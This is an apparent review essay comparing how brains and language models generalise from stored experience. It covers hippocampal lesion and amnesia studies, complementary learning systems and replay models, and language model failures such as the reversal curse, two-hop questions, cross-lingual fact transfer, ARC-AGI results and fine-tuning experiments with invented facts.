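Stouffer and Klein (2013), in *Lesions of the lateral entorhinal cortex disrupt non-spatial latent learning*, cited lesion studies in which latent learning depended on the entorhinal cortex, the main route between the hippocampus and the rest of the cortex, and not on the hippocampus itself. This was true both when rats acquired the information and when they used it. In their own experiment, rats that weren't thirsty spent time in two distinctive compartments, only one of which had a water bottle. Once thirsty, intact rats preferred the compartment where the water had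 been, but rats with damage to the outer part of the entorhinal cortex had no preference. The same damage did not affect latent learning about landmarks around a circular maze. Their summary of the earlier work is hard to reconcile with the inactivation experiment, which found that the hippocampus does have a role at retrieval.

Some of the strongest evidence on the other side comes from *The Role of the Hippocampus in Passive and Active Spatial Learning* (Kosaki, Lin and colleagues, 2014). The experimenters repeatedly put rats on a platform just under the water in one corner of a square pool. The rats could see the walls, one black and three white, but had never swum there. When the experimenters removed the platform and released the rats into the water, those with an intact hippocampus went mostly to the correct corner. Rats with hippocampal damage showed no clear preference for it, although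 they spent more time there than in one of the other corners and so may have learned a little. After several sessions of swimming to the platform, both groups preferred the correct corner.

The contrast resembles the one between trained and latent uses of a fact. Sitting on the platform shows a rat where safety is, but swimming there is a new task. The damaged rats could learn the task by practising it, but not from what they had seen. Kosaki and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus is needed for linking a goal to its surroundings, whereas animals can often learn which movement to make in response to a landmark without using the hippocampus. On balance, the rat studies support a role for the hippocampus in some latent learning. They don't establish that it is always necessary or that the rats were recalling individual events.

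### Slow and rigid learning in amnesia

Results from patients are also mixed. Catherine Myers and colleagues studied people with amnesia from damage in and around the hippocampus, using tasks in which exposure to a cue affects later learning about it. This is latent learning in a looser sense than Blodgett's, because exposure can slow later learning as well as help it. In 2000 they concluded that the damage disrupted changes in how patients represented the cues but spared changes in attention. In 2003 they reported that such a task could distinguish the effects of this damage from those of damage to the basal ganglia, which are involved in habit learning.

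Peter Bayley and Larry Squire (2002) studied learning in a patient, E.P., who had almost no ability to form new memories of events. He had lost the hippocampus on both sides and much of the nearby cortex. They taught him invented three-word sentences such as "Venom caused fever" in 24 sessions over 12 weeks. He slowly became better at supplying the last word, though he remained far worse than healthy people. When they replaced the middle word with a synonym, as in "Venom induced...", his improvement disappeared. He also seemed unaware that he knew the answers.

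E.P.'s learning looks a lot like the parametric learning described earlier. He needed many repetitions, and what he learned stayed tied to the form he had practised it in. Healthy people can learn such a sentence in a few readings and reword it at once. But E.P. is one patient with damage to several brain regions, so his case cannot show whether his knowledge was rigid because he lost episodic memory or because he lost conscious memory for facts in general.

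Amnesia doesn't remove all useful knowledge, and most memory tasks draw on more than one system. Kumaran and colleagues give the example of learning word pairs. Patients with hippocampal damage are worse than healthy people at recalling the second word when they see the first. Both groups recall related pairs, such as "dog" and "cat", better than pairs with no obvious link, such as "city" and "tiger". In the researchers' account, older knowledge in the neocortex supplies the association between "dog" and "cat", while the hippocampus links a pair to the list on which the person saw it.

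### Why a brain might need a fast store

James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems in 1995. They started from the problem of catastrophic interference. To demonstrate it, they trained a network on facts about plants and animals and then introduced the penguin, a bird that swims but cannot fly. The network learned the new facts quickly when they trained it on the penguin alone, but it lost some of what it knew about other animals. Mixing the penguin in with the old examples slowed learning but did little damage to the network's earlier knowledge.

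The arithmetic is easy to follow in a network with one output and no hidden units. Suppose its answer to an input $x$ is $w \cdot x$, and that its answer to a new item $x_2$ is wrong by an amount $e_2$. A single gradient step can correct that answer completely, if the step is large enough. The same step changes the answer to an old item $x_1$ by

$$\Delta y_1 = e_2\,\frac{x_1 \cdot x_2}{x_2 \cdot x_2}$$

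The fraction measures how much the two inputs overlap. Suppose a driver uses the same car park every day. The memory of each visit has ten active features, and the memories of yesterday and today share eight of them, so the fraction is 0.8. Learning today's parking spot in one step then shifts the answer about yesterday by 80 percent of the correction to the answer about today. If the two memories share no active features, the answer about yesterday doesn't change.

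The same overlap also produces generalisation. If the network learns that one bird lays eggs, a large overlap lets it apply this to other birds without further training. A memory store that removes the overlap to protect its memories can no longer generalise in this direct way. In the theory, the brain deals with this conflict by using overlapping codes in the neocortex and separate ones in the hippocampus.

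According to Kumaran and colleagues, the separation starts in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. It selects a distinct pattern of activity in the neighbouring region, CA3, for each experience, even when two are very similar. The connections among the active neurons then strengthen. Later, a few features of the event can reactivate the whole pattern, a process called pattern completion, and connections back to the neocortex bring the rest of the experience to mind. The driver who sees the ticket machine can therefore remember where the car is, provided the cue reactivates today's pattern and not yesterday's.

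The neocortex can also learn gradually from the stored event. The hippocampus repeatedly reactivates the memory, interleaved with other memories or new experiences, so that each repetition changes the neocortical connections only slightly. This reactivation is called replay, and the gradual change it causes is called consolidation. Once consolidation is complete, a person can recall the memory without the hippocampus.

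Recordings from rodents show that while a rat rests or sleeps, cells that fired at successive places on a route replay the sequence about 20 times faster than during the journey. These bursts of replay coincide with changes in neocortical activity. Disrupting the bursts impairs consolidation in rats, which is better evidence than the recordings alone that replay contributes to consolidation. Kumaran and colleagues leave open which older memories the brain mixes in with a new one. They also revise the original theory in two ways. Replay seems to favour rewarding events, so it may give rare but important experiences more weight than their frequency would. The neocortex can also learn quickly when new information fits what it has already learned.

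The interference argument applies to machines as well as brains. But a brain receives its experiences one after another and cannot shuffle them as they arrive, whereas a language model's main training mixes documents from many sources. This mixing already provides much of the interleaving that the theory attributes to replay. The argument therefore matters most for machines that must keep learning from a stream of new experience, and engineers have long used replay in such machines. It does not explain why a model trained on well-mixed data would still fail to reverse a fact.

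### Making an inference from separate episodes

People and animals can combine separate experiences within a single session, and the evidence suggests that the hippocampus takes part. This is difficult for the theory to explain, because pattern separation keeps similar experiences apart in the hippocampus, which should make it bad at combining them. *Generalization Through the Recurrent Interaction of Episodic Memories* (Kumaran and McClelland, 2012) proposed a model called REMERGE to explain how the hippocampus combines them.

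The main example is transitive inference. A person learns by trial and error that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E, seeing one pair at a time. The person then chooses between B and D, which have never appeared together. Each has won in one pair and lost in another, so counting rewards doesn't show which is right. The right answer is B, and inferring it depends on combining the memory that B beats C with the memory that C beats D.

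REMERGE has one layer of units for the items and another with a unit for each remembered pair, and activity runs in both directions between the layers. A simplified calculation shows why the two-way flow matters. If B and D each have an activity of 1, all four pair units receive the same input of 1, because each pair contains exactly one of these items.

Now let every pair unit send a quarter of its activity back to its two items. C receives feedback from both the B–C and C–D memories, but A and E receive it from only one memory each:

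| Item | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity after feedback | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

When these activities return to the pair layer, B–C and C–D each receive 2, while A–B and D–E each receive 1.75. The B–C memory, in which B won, is now more active than the D–E memory, in which D won, so the model chooses B. No unit represents the order from A to E, and the four memories remain separate. The inference comes from their interaction when the question is asked.

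The actual model uses the same kind of loop, but with gradual updating and competition between memories. Kumaran and McClelland also used the model to simulate an experiment in which some replay in rats followed shortcuts the animals had never taken. In their account, a replayed sequence can combine several episodes.

Other theorists think the brain combines the memories earlier. In their accounts, learning that C beats D reactivates the memory of B beating C, and the brain stores the two with overlapping codes. We can't tell which happened from a correct answer about B and D alone. The difference matters for the proposal about machines because REMERGE, much like retrieval, leaves episodes unchanged until a question makes them relevant. If brains instead link episodes in advance, a closer machine counterpart would work out the implications of new data before storing the data.

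### A statistical learner inside the hippocampus

Complementary Hippocampal Operations for Representing Statistics and Episodes, or C-HORSE, is a model in which part of the hippocampus generalises without drawing on individual episodes. *A neural network model of hippocampal contributions to category learning* describes its two pathways. One runs from the entorhinal cortex through the dentate gyrus and CA3 to the CA1 region. It has sparse connections, learns fast and keeps similar items apart. The other runs directly from the entorhinal cortex to CA1. Its representations overlap more, and in most of the simulations it learns at a tenth of the speed, though still much faster than the neocortex, which takes days or longer.

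In one simulation, the model learned three kinds of invented satellite, with five examples of each. One example of each kind had only features typical of that kind, and the other four each had one unique feature. Human volunteers had learned the same categories in an earlier experiment. In the simulation, researchers could cut one pathway and leave the other intact, which was impossible with the volunteers.

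The model could not recall features unique to individual satellites when it had only the direct pathway. When it had only the pathway through CA3, it recalled them slightly better than the complete model did. Across three category tasks, the direct pathway was better at learning what members had in common and applying it to new examples. The model matched people's mixture of general and particular knowledge only when it had both pathways.

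This makes the lesion evidence harder to interpret. If a person with hippocampal damage generalises badly, the cause could be the loss of episodes, as in REMERGE, or the loss of a fast statistical learner in the same structure. People with hippocampal amnesia usually have only partial difficulty with category learning. This is consistent with both models, since other parts of the brain also learn categories. A cleaner test would need to remove memories of particular events while leaving the direct pathway intact, which natural brain damage rarely does.

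### How much to consolidate

Standard accounts of consolidation, in which replay moves memories from the hippocampus to the neocortex, give no clear reason why replay should stop before it has moved all of them. Weinan Sun and colleagues argued in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (2023) that transferring everything would often make generalisation worse, because real experiences contain chance details as well as regularities.

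Their model has a "teacher", which generates experiences, a "notebook", which stores them, and a "student", which learns from the notebook by replay. The notebook represents the hippocampus and the student represents the neocortex. When the teacher's outputs are fully predictable from its inputs, more replay makes the student better at new cases. When the outputs are partly unpredictable, the student improves at first, but with more replay it begins to fit the unpredictable part and its errors on new cases rise.

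The effect appears even if the student has to learn a single number $w$. Say it starts from 0 and has one stored episode, in which the value was $w + \varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is an accident that averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$. Replay moves the student's estimate a fraction $a$ of the way to the stored value, so its expected squared error is

$$E(a) = (1-a)^2 w^2 + a^2\sigma^2$$

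which is smallest when

$$a = \frac{w^2}{w^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With no accidents, the best choice is $a = 1$, which means the student should copy the episode completely. If the accidental part is typically as large as the regular part, so that $\sigma^2 = w^2$, the best choice is $a = 1/2$, which gives an error of $w^2/2$. Copying the whole episode would give an error of $w^2$, the same as learning nothing.

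Sun and colleagues therefore propose that the brain consolidates a memory only as far as this improves generalisation and leaves the rest to the hippocampus. A reliable pattern would move to the neocortex, while the details of a particular afternoon might depend on the hippocampus for as long as they last. This could help explain why damage to the hippocampus erases some old memories and spares others. The theory requires the brain to judge how predictable an experience is, and how it does so is a separate problem.

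This is a reason for a machine to keep both a store and weights, but it differs from the argument about Plato and Aristotle. Sun and colleagues want to keep accidental details out of the general learner because those details would mislead it. The sentence about Plato is reliable, but reversing it is hard because the model was never trained to do so.

### Children who generalise without the details

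If people generalise by retrieving episodes, those who remember an episode better should be better at applying it. Ngo, Benear and colleagues (2021), in *Contingency of semantic generalization on episodic specificity varies across development*, tested this with 70 children aged 3 to 8 and 29 young adults. Each person saw 20 cartoon characters, each collecting objects of a particular type, such as musical instruments, in several places. They then had to pick a new object that each character would like. Adults were more likely to choose correctly when they remembered which object the character had collected in which place. Children's success was related to remembering which objects they had seen, but not to remembering which character had collected them and where.

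Karjack, Newcombe and Ngo (2025), in *The dependence of children's generalization on episodic memory varies with age*, used a task that separates levels of abstraction. They showed 121 children aged 3 to 8 a series of animals finding homes in two invented towns. All the mammals went to one town and all the birds to the other, and each species had its own place within its town. Three horses might all settle at a castle, each at a different spot around it.

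The children then had to say where a new horse would live, where a familiar horse would go if it had to choose a new place, and where a baby horse would go. In a more abstract test, they chose a town for a species they had not seen, such as a deer. The researchers also asked them to put each original animal back in its exact position and measured how far off they were.

On the three tests about familiar species, children did better when they had placed the relevant animals more accurately. This link grew stronger with age but was present even at ages 3 to 5. The test with new species showed no detectable link. In the statistical models, the coefficient relating placement error to success was −1.38 for new animals of a familiar species and −0.05 for new species.

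Only fairly coarse detail mattered. When a child had put all three members of a species in the right place, remembering their exact positions more precisely gave no further advantage. Younger children also often generalised correctly when their memory of the three animals was unreliable, which was the main reason the link between memory and generalisation was weaker for them. They must have had some other source of knowledge, perhaps a rough sense of where horses go that had formed without lasting memories of each one.

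These are correlations, and a child who paid attention to the horses would probably both remember and generalise better. Comparing trials within the same child doesn't remove this problem, because attention varies from one animal to the next. The measure for new species was also less precise. No particular animal was the relevant one, so the researchers had to average placement errors over all the mammals or all the birds. The study therefore moderately supports the idea that people use episodes for inferences close to their experience, and it weakens the idea that all quick generalisation works this way. If children have another way to generalise, a machine might also make some of these inferences without an episodic store.

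### The order of practice in people and networks

The sorting experiments described earlier, in which networks learned rules from their context, come from *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025), a wider comparison with human learning. It concerns the long-standing puzzle of why people learn a task with a simple rule better when related examples are grouped in blocks, but learn a task without one better when the examples are mixed.

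In one of the human experiments that Russin and colleagues used, people had to learn where coloured animals belonged on a grid. The colour set one coordinate and the kind of animal set the other. People saw 9 of the 25 combinations and had to work out the remaining 16. When related examples were shown in blocks, 47 of 58 participants could do this, compared with 36 of 60 when the order was mixed.

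A transformer that learned the task only through its weights could memorise the 9 examples, but it failed on the new combinations. It also did worse with blocks than with mixed practice, because learning the second block overwrote the first. After practice on many similar tasks, a network could read the 9 examples in its context and fill in nearly all the rest, and it did better with blocks than with mixed practice. When Russin and colleagues rotated the grid so that no simple rule applied, learning from context failed. The resulting errors caused more changes to the weights, and mixed practice became better again. One network reproduced two patterns that psychologists have often explained with two separate systems.

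This result was partly due to the researchers' training design, because the practice tasks followed simple rules and came in blocks. They then tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, language models now several generations old whose training had no such design. Both models also inferred the new combinations from context, did better with blocks and did poorly on the rotated grid.

Learning from context weakened later recall in both people and networks. A network prevented from attending to some of the examples made more errors while learning but recalled the answers better once the examples were gone. In other experiments, people who had to keep more items in mind learned more slowly but retained more afterwards.

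Russin and colleagues compare in-context learning to working memory, which holds a few things in mind for immediate use, rather than to episodic memory. Their networks had no store from which to retrieve an example after it left the context. The comparison therefore supports the part of the proposal in which information becomes easier to recombine once it is in context. Their experiments did not test whether a system can find the right episode when it needs one, because the examples were already in context.

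## Failures observed in trained models

Researchers get commercial language models already trained, and developers rarely publish the training data. Researchers can still ask a model questions and compare its answers. These tests show how often failures to generalise occur in systems that people use, but the results go out of date quickly because new models appear every few months.

### Image classifiers in new conditions

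Researchers first measured the problem on a large scale in image classifiers. The usual test was ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 kinds of object. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, although the ones that had done best on the old set generally did best on the new one too. In the same year Andrei Barbu and colleagues published ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects taken from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. Classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet.

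John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks did significantly worse on those X-rays in three of five comparisons. Networks could also identify an X-ray's hospital system with more than 99.9 percent accuracy. Pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than in the others', so recognising the hospital helped predict the diagnosis.

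Later models closed much of the gap. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP and an older network both scored 76 percent on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72 percent and the older network 33. Alex Fang and colleagues (2022) traced most of this robustness to the variety of CLIP's training images. A chair photographed from an odd angle is out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet, but perhaps not for one trained on a large part of the internet. CLIP may have done better mainly because fewer of the test images were of a kind it had not seen in training, and the same doubt applies to most tests of language models.

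### Celebrities and their parents

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDB. It named the parent 79 percent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of child and parent. When they gave it each parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time, even though they allowed ten attempts at each question and counted one right answer as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

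The two percentages have different denominators. Berglund and colleagues asked the second question only about pairs that GPT-4 had already identified in the first direction, so on those pairs the comparison is between 100 percent and 33 percent. This selection also somewhat favours the first direction, because it excludes any pair that GPT-4 could identify only when given the parent's name.

OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving out information about private individuals, who could include a celebrity's mother. Berglund and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the first Llama models, which had not had that kind of training. All of them were much better at naming the parent than the child.

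The likely reason is that far more text introduces Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother than introduces Tom Cruise as her son. But her name is also rare, and a model may represent a rare name poorly wherever it appears in the sentence. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Berglund and colleagues called its conclusions tentative. Their fine-tuning experiment with fictional celebrities avoids the problem because they controlled how often each name appeared.

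They also cite Roger Grosse and colleagues (2023), who estimated how much individual training documents influenced a trained model's outputs. A document that stated a fact in the opposite order to the question barely influenced the answer. This evidence comes from ordinary pretraining, so it supports the same reading of the celebrity result without relying on questions about famous people.

The results of repeating the test on a current model would be hard to interpret. *The Reversal Curse* contains the sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", and many articles have since discussed the example. A newer model may therefore answer correctly only because its training data included the answer.

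### Questions that join two facts

Answering a two-hop question requires using one fact to find another. For example, to name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Beethoven died, a model has to recall that Beethoven died at 56 and that element 56 is barium. A person could do this in their head, and the test is whether a language model can do it without writing down the 56.

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) reports an early large test, using 45,595 prompts that covered 52 ways of combining two facts. The researchers examined the models' internal workings as well as their answers. They tested whether a prompt that mentioned a person only indirectly, such as through a song, made the model internally recall that person, and whether stronger recall then helped it use what it knew about them. The evidence was weak on average, but for up to 23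 percent of the combinations, both steps appeared in more than 80 percent of cases.

A correct answer alone would have been weaker evidence, because the first and last items in the chain may occur together in the training text. A biography of a singer can mention both the song and the singer's mother, so a model could link the two without recalling the singer. Barium and Beethoven are a better test because hardly anyone has had a reason to write about them together.

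Models have improved a great deal on questions like the Beethoven one. When they had to answer immediately, GPT-4 got about 10 percent of a set of two-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, got 60 percent. Gemini 3 Pro achieved this score when the numbers from 1 to 300 were inserted between the question and the answer, and it scored 46 percent without them. This meaningless text gives the network more computation but no written reasoning. With it, Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34 percent of three-hop questions correctly, but no model in that comparison could answer four-hop questions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could answer some four- and five-hop questions that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly got wrong.

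So current models can combine facts from their weights without writing out the intermediate steps, though less reliably as the chain gets longer or the facts get rarer. Reversing a fact may still be a separate difficulty. Each step in the Beethoven question runs in a direction that is common in ordinary text, so a longer chain of such steps does not require the model to store any fact in a form that training never rewarded.

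### Facts known in one language

In 2023, the German Wikipedia had an article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt in German, but the Wikipedias in eleven other major languages did not. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, used gaps like this to find facts that a model had probably learned in only one language. They wrote 384 questions from such articles and translated each into the other eleven languages, with human checks.

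Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best of the eight models tested, was right in both the original language and the language of the question in 41.6 percent of cases. When it was right in the original language, it was also right in the language of the question 65.0 percent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that it was right in the original language about 64 percent of the time. It therefore failed 36 percent of the test because it could not give the fact even in the original language, and another 22 percent because the fact did not transfer to the language of the question. Transfer was much better between languages with the same script. It was 100 percent from German to Indonesian but 23.5 percent from Portuguese to Japanese.

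Goldman and colleagues also gave a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, increasing amounts of help:

| Help in the prompt | Right in both languages (%) | Right in the question's language, if right in the original (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 62.3 |
| General hint to use knowledge from another language | 35.3 | 64.4 |
| Name of the original language | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| Title of the original article | 47.4 | 75.8 |
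| Text of the original article | 94.3 | 96.0 |

The last row is what we'd expect if the model can use a fact flexibly once it is in context. But the text also supplies facts that the model never learned, so the jump from 34.5 to 94.3 percent is partly due to new information. The title can also reveal the answer, since "Tobias Meister" is the answer to the question about Brad Pitt. The name of the language reveals very little, but it still raised transfer by nearly eight points. Some of the missing facts must therefore have been in the weights, even though the model did not retrieve them when asked the original question.

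The transfer figures have a flaw that makes models look worse than they are. Suppose a model answers every question correctly half the time in every language, and its successes are independent. It does equally well in every language, but after a right answer in German it will be right in English only half the time, so its transfer score is 50 percent. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by asking each question ten times and fitting a line relating a model's success rate in the original language to its success rate in the others, where a slope of 1 means no loss between languages.

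By this measure, OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS 20B and 120B both have a slope of about 0.82 on the questions from *ECLeKTic*. The larger model has learned more facts and has a higher transfer score, 61 against 53.5, but it is no better at carrying facts across languages. Across twenty models, some from 2026, Bajpai and colleagues found clear improvement over time. Models now transfer almost fully on two other benchmarks, one of mathematics and one of multiple-choice reasoning questions. Those benchmarks draw on knowledge that exists in many languages, so the remaining loss is mostly with obscure local facts.

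*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with simpler questions. It tested 14 models, in 13 languages, on which country a city, artist or festival belongs to. Llama-3-70B's error rate was 2.4 percent when the question was in the language of the country concerned and 9.9 percent otherwise. For the smaller Llama-3-8B, the rates were 4.6 and 25.8 percent.

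These numbers are hard to take at face value, because some of the gap may come from models guessing the country from the language, which is an associative cue. In one example, models asked in Arabic said that the artist Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia, but failed when asked in English. A model that answered "Saudi Arabia" to every question in Arabic would make no errors in the favourable condition. The questions in *ECLeKTic* have more varied answers, so guessing this way would not help a model much there.

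Lampinen and colleagues classify the failures with reversals, two-hop questions and transfer between languages as failures of latent learning. Models have become much better at two-hop questions, but transfer between languages has improved more slowly.

### Long reasoning and search

Most current models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which changes what a test of knowledge measures. Writing out the steps can turn a two-hop question into two one-hop questions. For example, a model that first writes "Beethoven died at 56" has the number in its context, and then only has to recall which element has atomic number 56.

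Reasoning can also help a model answer a reversed question. Asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model might list famous actors, recall each one's mother and stop when the name matches. Each recall runs from child to parent, the direction covered in training. This works when the model can guess what kind of person to look for and the list of candidates is short. For an obscure person with no such clue, the model would have to search through every person it can recall.

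Reasoning in several languages also recovers some facts that a model fails to recall in the language of the question. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), accuracy on the *ECLeKTic* questions averaged 38.4 percent when the model worked in the language of the question, and 59.3 percent with the best method that combined reasoning in several languages. Part of the gain comes from more attempts, since a baseline with thirteen attempts reached 50.6 percent. No outside information entered the prompt, so the extra correct answers came from the weights. A single wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model does not have the fact.

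A model with a search tool can answer a question without having learned the fact in training. Its score then depends on whether the search finds a suitable page and whether the model can use it. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use the page in *Where's Waldo?*. They put two Wikipedia articles on the same subject into the prompt, one in English and one in another language, and asked about something that only the non-English article mentioned. To rule out recall, they chose facts from after each model's training ended and dropped any question that the model could answer without the articles.

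The larger commercial models, including GPT-5.5, did about equally well whichever language the question was in. Three small open models with 8 billion weights did 12 to 18 percentage points worse when asked in English, so having the fact in context did not fully remove the language barrier for them.

Ki and colleagues then altered the English article so that it contradicted the other. Models tended to follow the article in the language of the question, so an English speaker and a Korean speaker could get different answers from the same two articles. A memory store would not fix this, because both articles were already in the context and the problem was choosing between them. This problem persists in models from 2026.

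Testing the weights alone requires turning off both reasoning and search, and some models have no setting to turn reasoning off. People who use a model with both will see fewer of these failures, even if the network stores facts just as rigidly.

### Novel puzzles

A model that answers a factual question correctly may have seen the answer in training. The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to avoid this problem by using puzzles that need almost no knowledge. In the first two versions, each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and each pair shows a grid before and after a change. The solver works out the rule behind the change and applies it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old solutions is of limited help.

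In the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-2, four teams scored above 85 percent on a hidden set of puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent, while the previous year's winner scored 24.03 percent. The teams' programs ran offline and could adapt to each puzzle as they worked on it.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small interactive games with no instructions. A player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. According to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent that spring.

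Researchers at OpenAI found that much of GPT-5.6 Sol's difficulty with the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came from how the test ran the model (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). They let it keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the record when it grew too long, which tripled its score. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up.

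By September the scores had changed completely. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two set-ups, one in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write and another that preserves its reasoning between moves:

| Reasoning effort | Notes only (%) | Reasoning preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

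It also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of the levels. Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent in December with its reasoning preserved.

The model's score depended heavily on reasoning effort when it had only its notes, but medium effort was enough when its earlier reasoning was preserved. Access to its own recent experience therefore mattered more than extra reasoning, which gives some support to the idea that past experience is most useful when it is brought back into context. But all of that experience came from a single game, so the model did not have to search thousands of episodes for a relevant one, as an episodic memory would.

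It is also unclear how new the games were to the models. The test games are not public, but ARC Prize has published others in the same format since March, and a developer could have trained a model on many similar games. The spring scores show that the models of that time lacked something, but give no reason to think that current models still lack it.

### Open problems in mathematics

In 2026 AI systems solved several long-standing open problems in mathematics. These results are the clearest evidence that trained models can go beyond their training data, because a model can't recall a proof that nobody has written. OpenAI's article on ARC-AGI-3 mentions one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture.

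The conjecture claims that every network of points joined by lines has a collection of loops that together use each line exactly twice, provided no single line is the only connection between two parts of the network. On a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces do this, because every edge borders two faces. Networks that cannot be drawn flat without lines crossing have no such ready-made outlines, and mathematicians had tried since the 1970s to prove that they also have such loops.

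Proving such a theorem and naming somebody's son make different demands on memory, which may be why the same kind of system can do the first and struggle with the second. While working on a proof, the model writes out its steps, so everything it has derived so far is in its context. It relies on its weights for known theorems and methods, which mathematicians have stated in many papers, in different forms and for different purposes. Training on such varied text should make them easier to recall from a new direction than a fact such as the name of a celebrity's mother, which usually appears in one kind of sentence.

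A proof still requires the model to recall a theorem in a setting where nobody had used it before, which is a flexible use of the weights. The mathematical results therefore rule out any strong claim that networks can only repeat stored patterns. They are less informative about how often such flexibility fails, because most failed attempts are not published. They also do not test whether a model can use a fact it learned in one form to answer a different question without any reasoning.

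### When the training data are unknown

A model may answer any of the factual tests correctly by recalling a sentence that the testers did not know about. A model that answers in both directions may also have stored the fact separately for each direction, and its answers alone would not distinguish it from a model that had learned the relation properly. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models whose training let them learn facts in both directions. They found little sign of a single stored fact that served for both, and their measurements fitted two separate entries.

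Models can also reach correct answers through shortcuts. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models relied on the wording of the question or on words that often occur together. It also cites evidence that recall, guesswork and such shortcuts involve different mechanisms inside the network. An ordinary question-and-answer test records only the answer, so it cannot distinguish between these mechanisms.

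A wrong answer is just as ambiguous, because models recall rare facts badly in any form. According to *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), even leading models have very low accuracy on the *ECLeKTic* questions because the facts are obscure. Goldman and colleagues limit this problem by looking separately at facts that the model knows in the original language. They still have to assume that a language with no Wikipedia article on a subject also lacks other text about it. If a French film magazine had written about Tobias Meister, a correct answer in French would count as transfer even if the model had recalled it from the magazine.

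Comparisons between old and new models have the same weakness. A new model usually has more weights, more training data and more training in reasoning, and its training text may include the older test and its answers. If it scores higher, we can't tell which of these differences is responsible. For the few models with published training data, researchers can search that data for the fact being tested. But a search for two names will miss a sentence that says "his mother" without naming her, and it won't show which of the matching sentences the model learned from.

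## Fine-tuning experiments: facts in the weights against facts in the prompt

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown training data by inventing facts. The composer Uriah Hawthorne and his work *Abyssal Melodies* do not exist, so a language model can learn about them only from sentences the researchers supply. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the researchers who invented this example also paired names with descriptions at random, so that the pairs would not match or contradict anything in the model's earlier training.

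Researchers can then supply the facts by fine-tuning the model on the sentences, which stores the facts in the weights, or by pasting the sentences into the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. If the model can answer a question in only one case, and everything else is equal, the difference must come from where the facts are.

A weakness of this method is that a model's failure with invented facts may partly reflect the way it learned them. Real facts usually appear in many kinds of document over a long training run, while the invented ones appear only in a small and rather uniform dataset at the very end.

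### Fictional celebrities

Uriah Hawthorne comes from *The Reversal Curse*, which also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 90 facts about fictional people. In 30 of them the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and in another 30 the description came first. The last 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed. The researchers wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order used, then tested the model with new wordings.

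| Order in training | Asked in the same order (%) | Asked in reverse (%) | Asked in reverse, with the statement in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

The 50 percent figure is low partly because answers had to match exactly, and a long description is harder to match than a name.

A model might have learned a little about the reversed fact without learning enough to answer. The researchers therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same dataset. They found no reliable difference in any of the twelve fine-tuned models they tested, which came in four sizes. We would expect this from the weight table with four entities, where training on "A, B" did not change the probability of A after B.

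A larger dataset of 40,000 documents didn't help, and neither did a different family of models. Including 30 facts in both orders didn't help either, though 30 may have been too few. Wang and Sun later got good results on reversals with thousands of entities and far more training.

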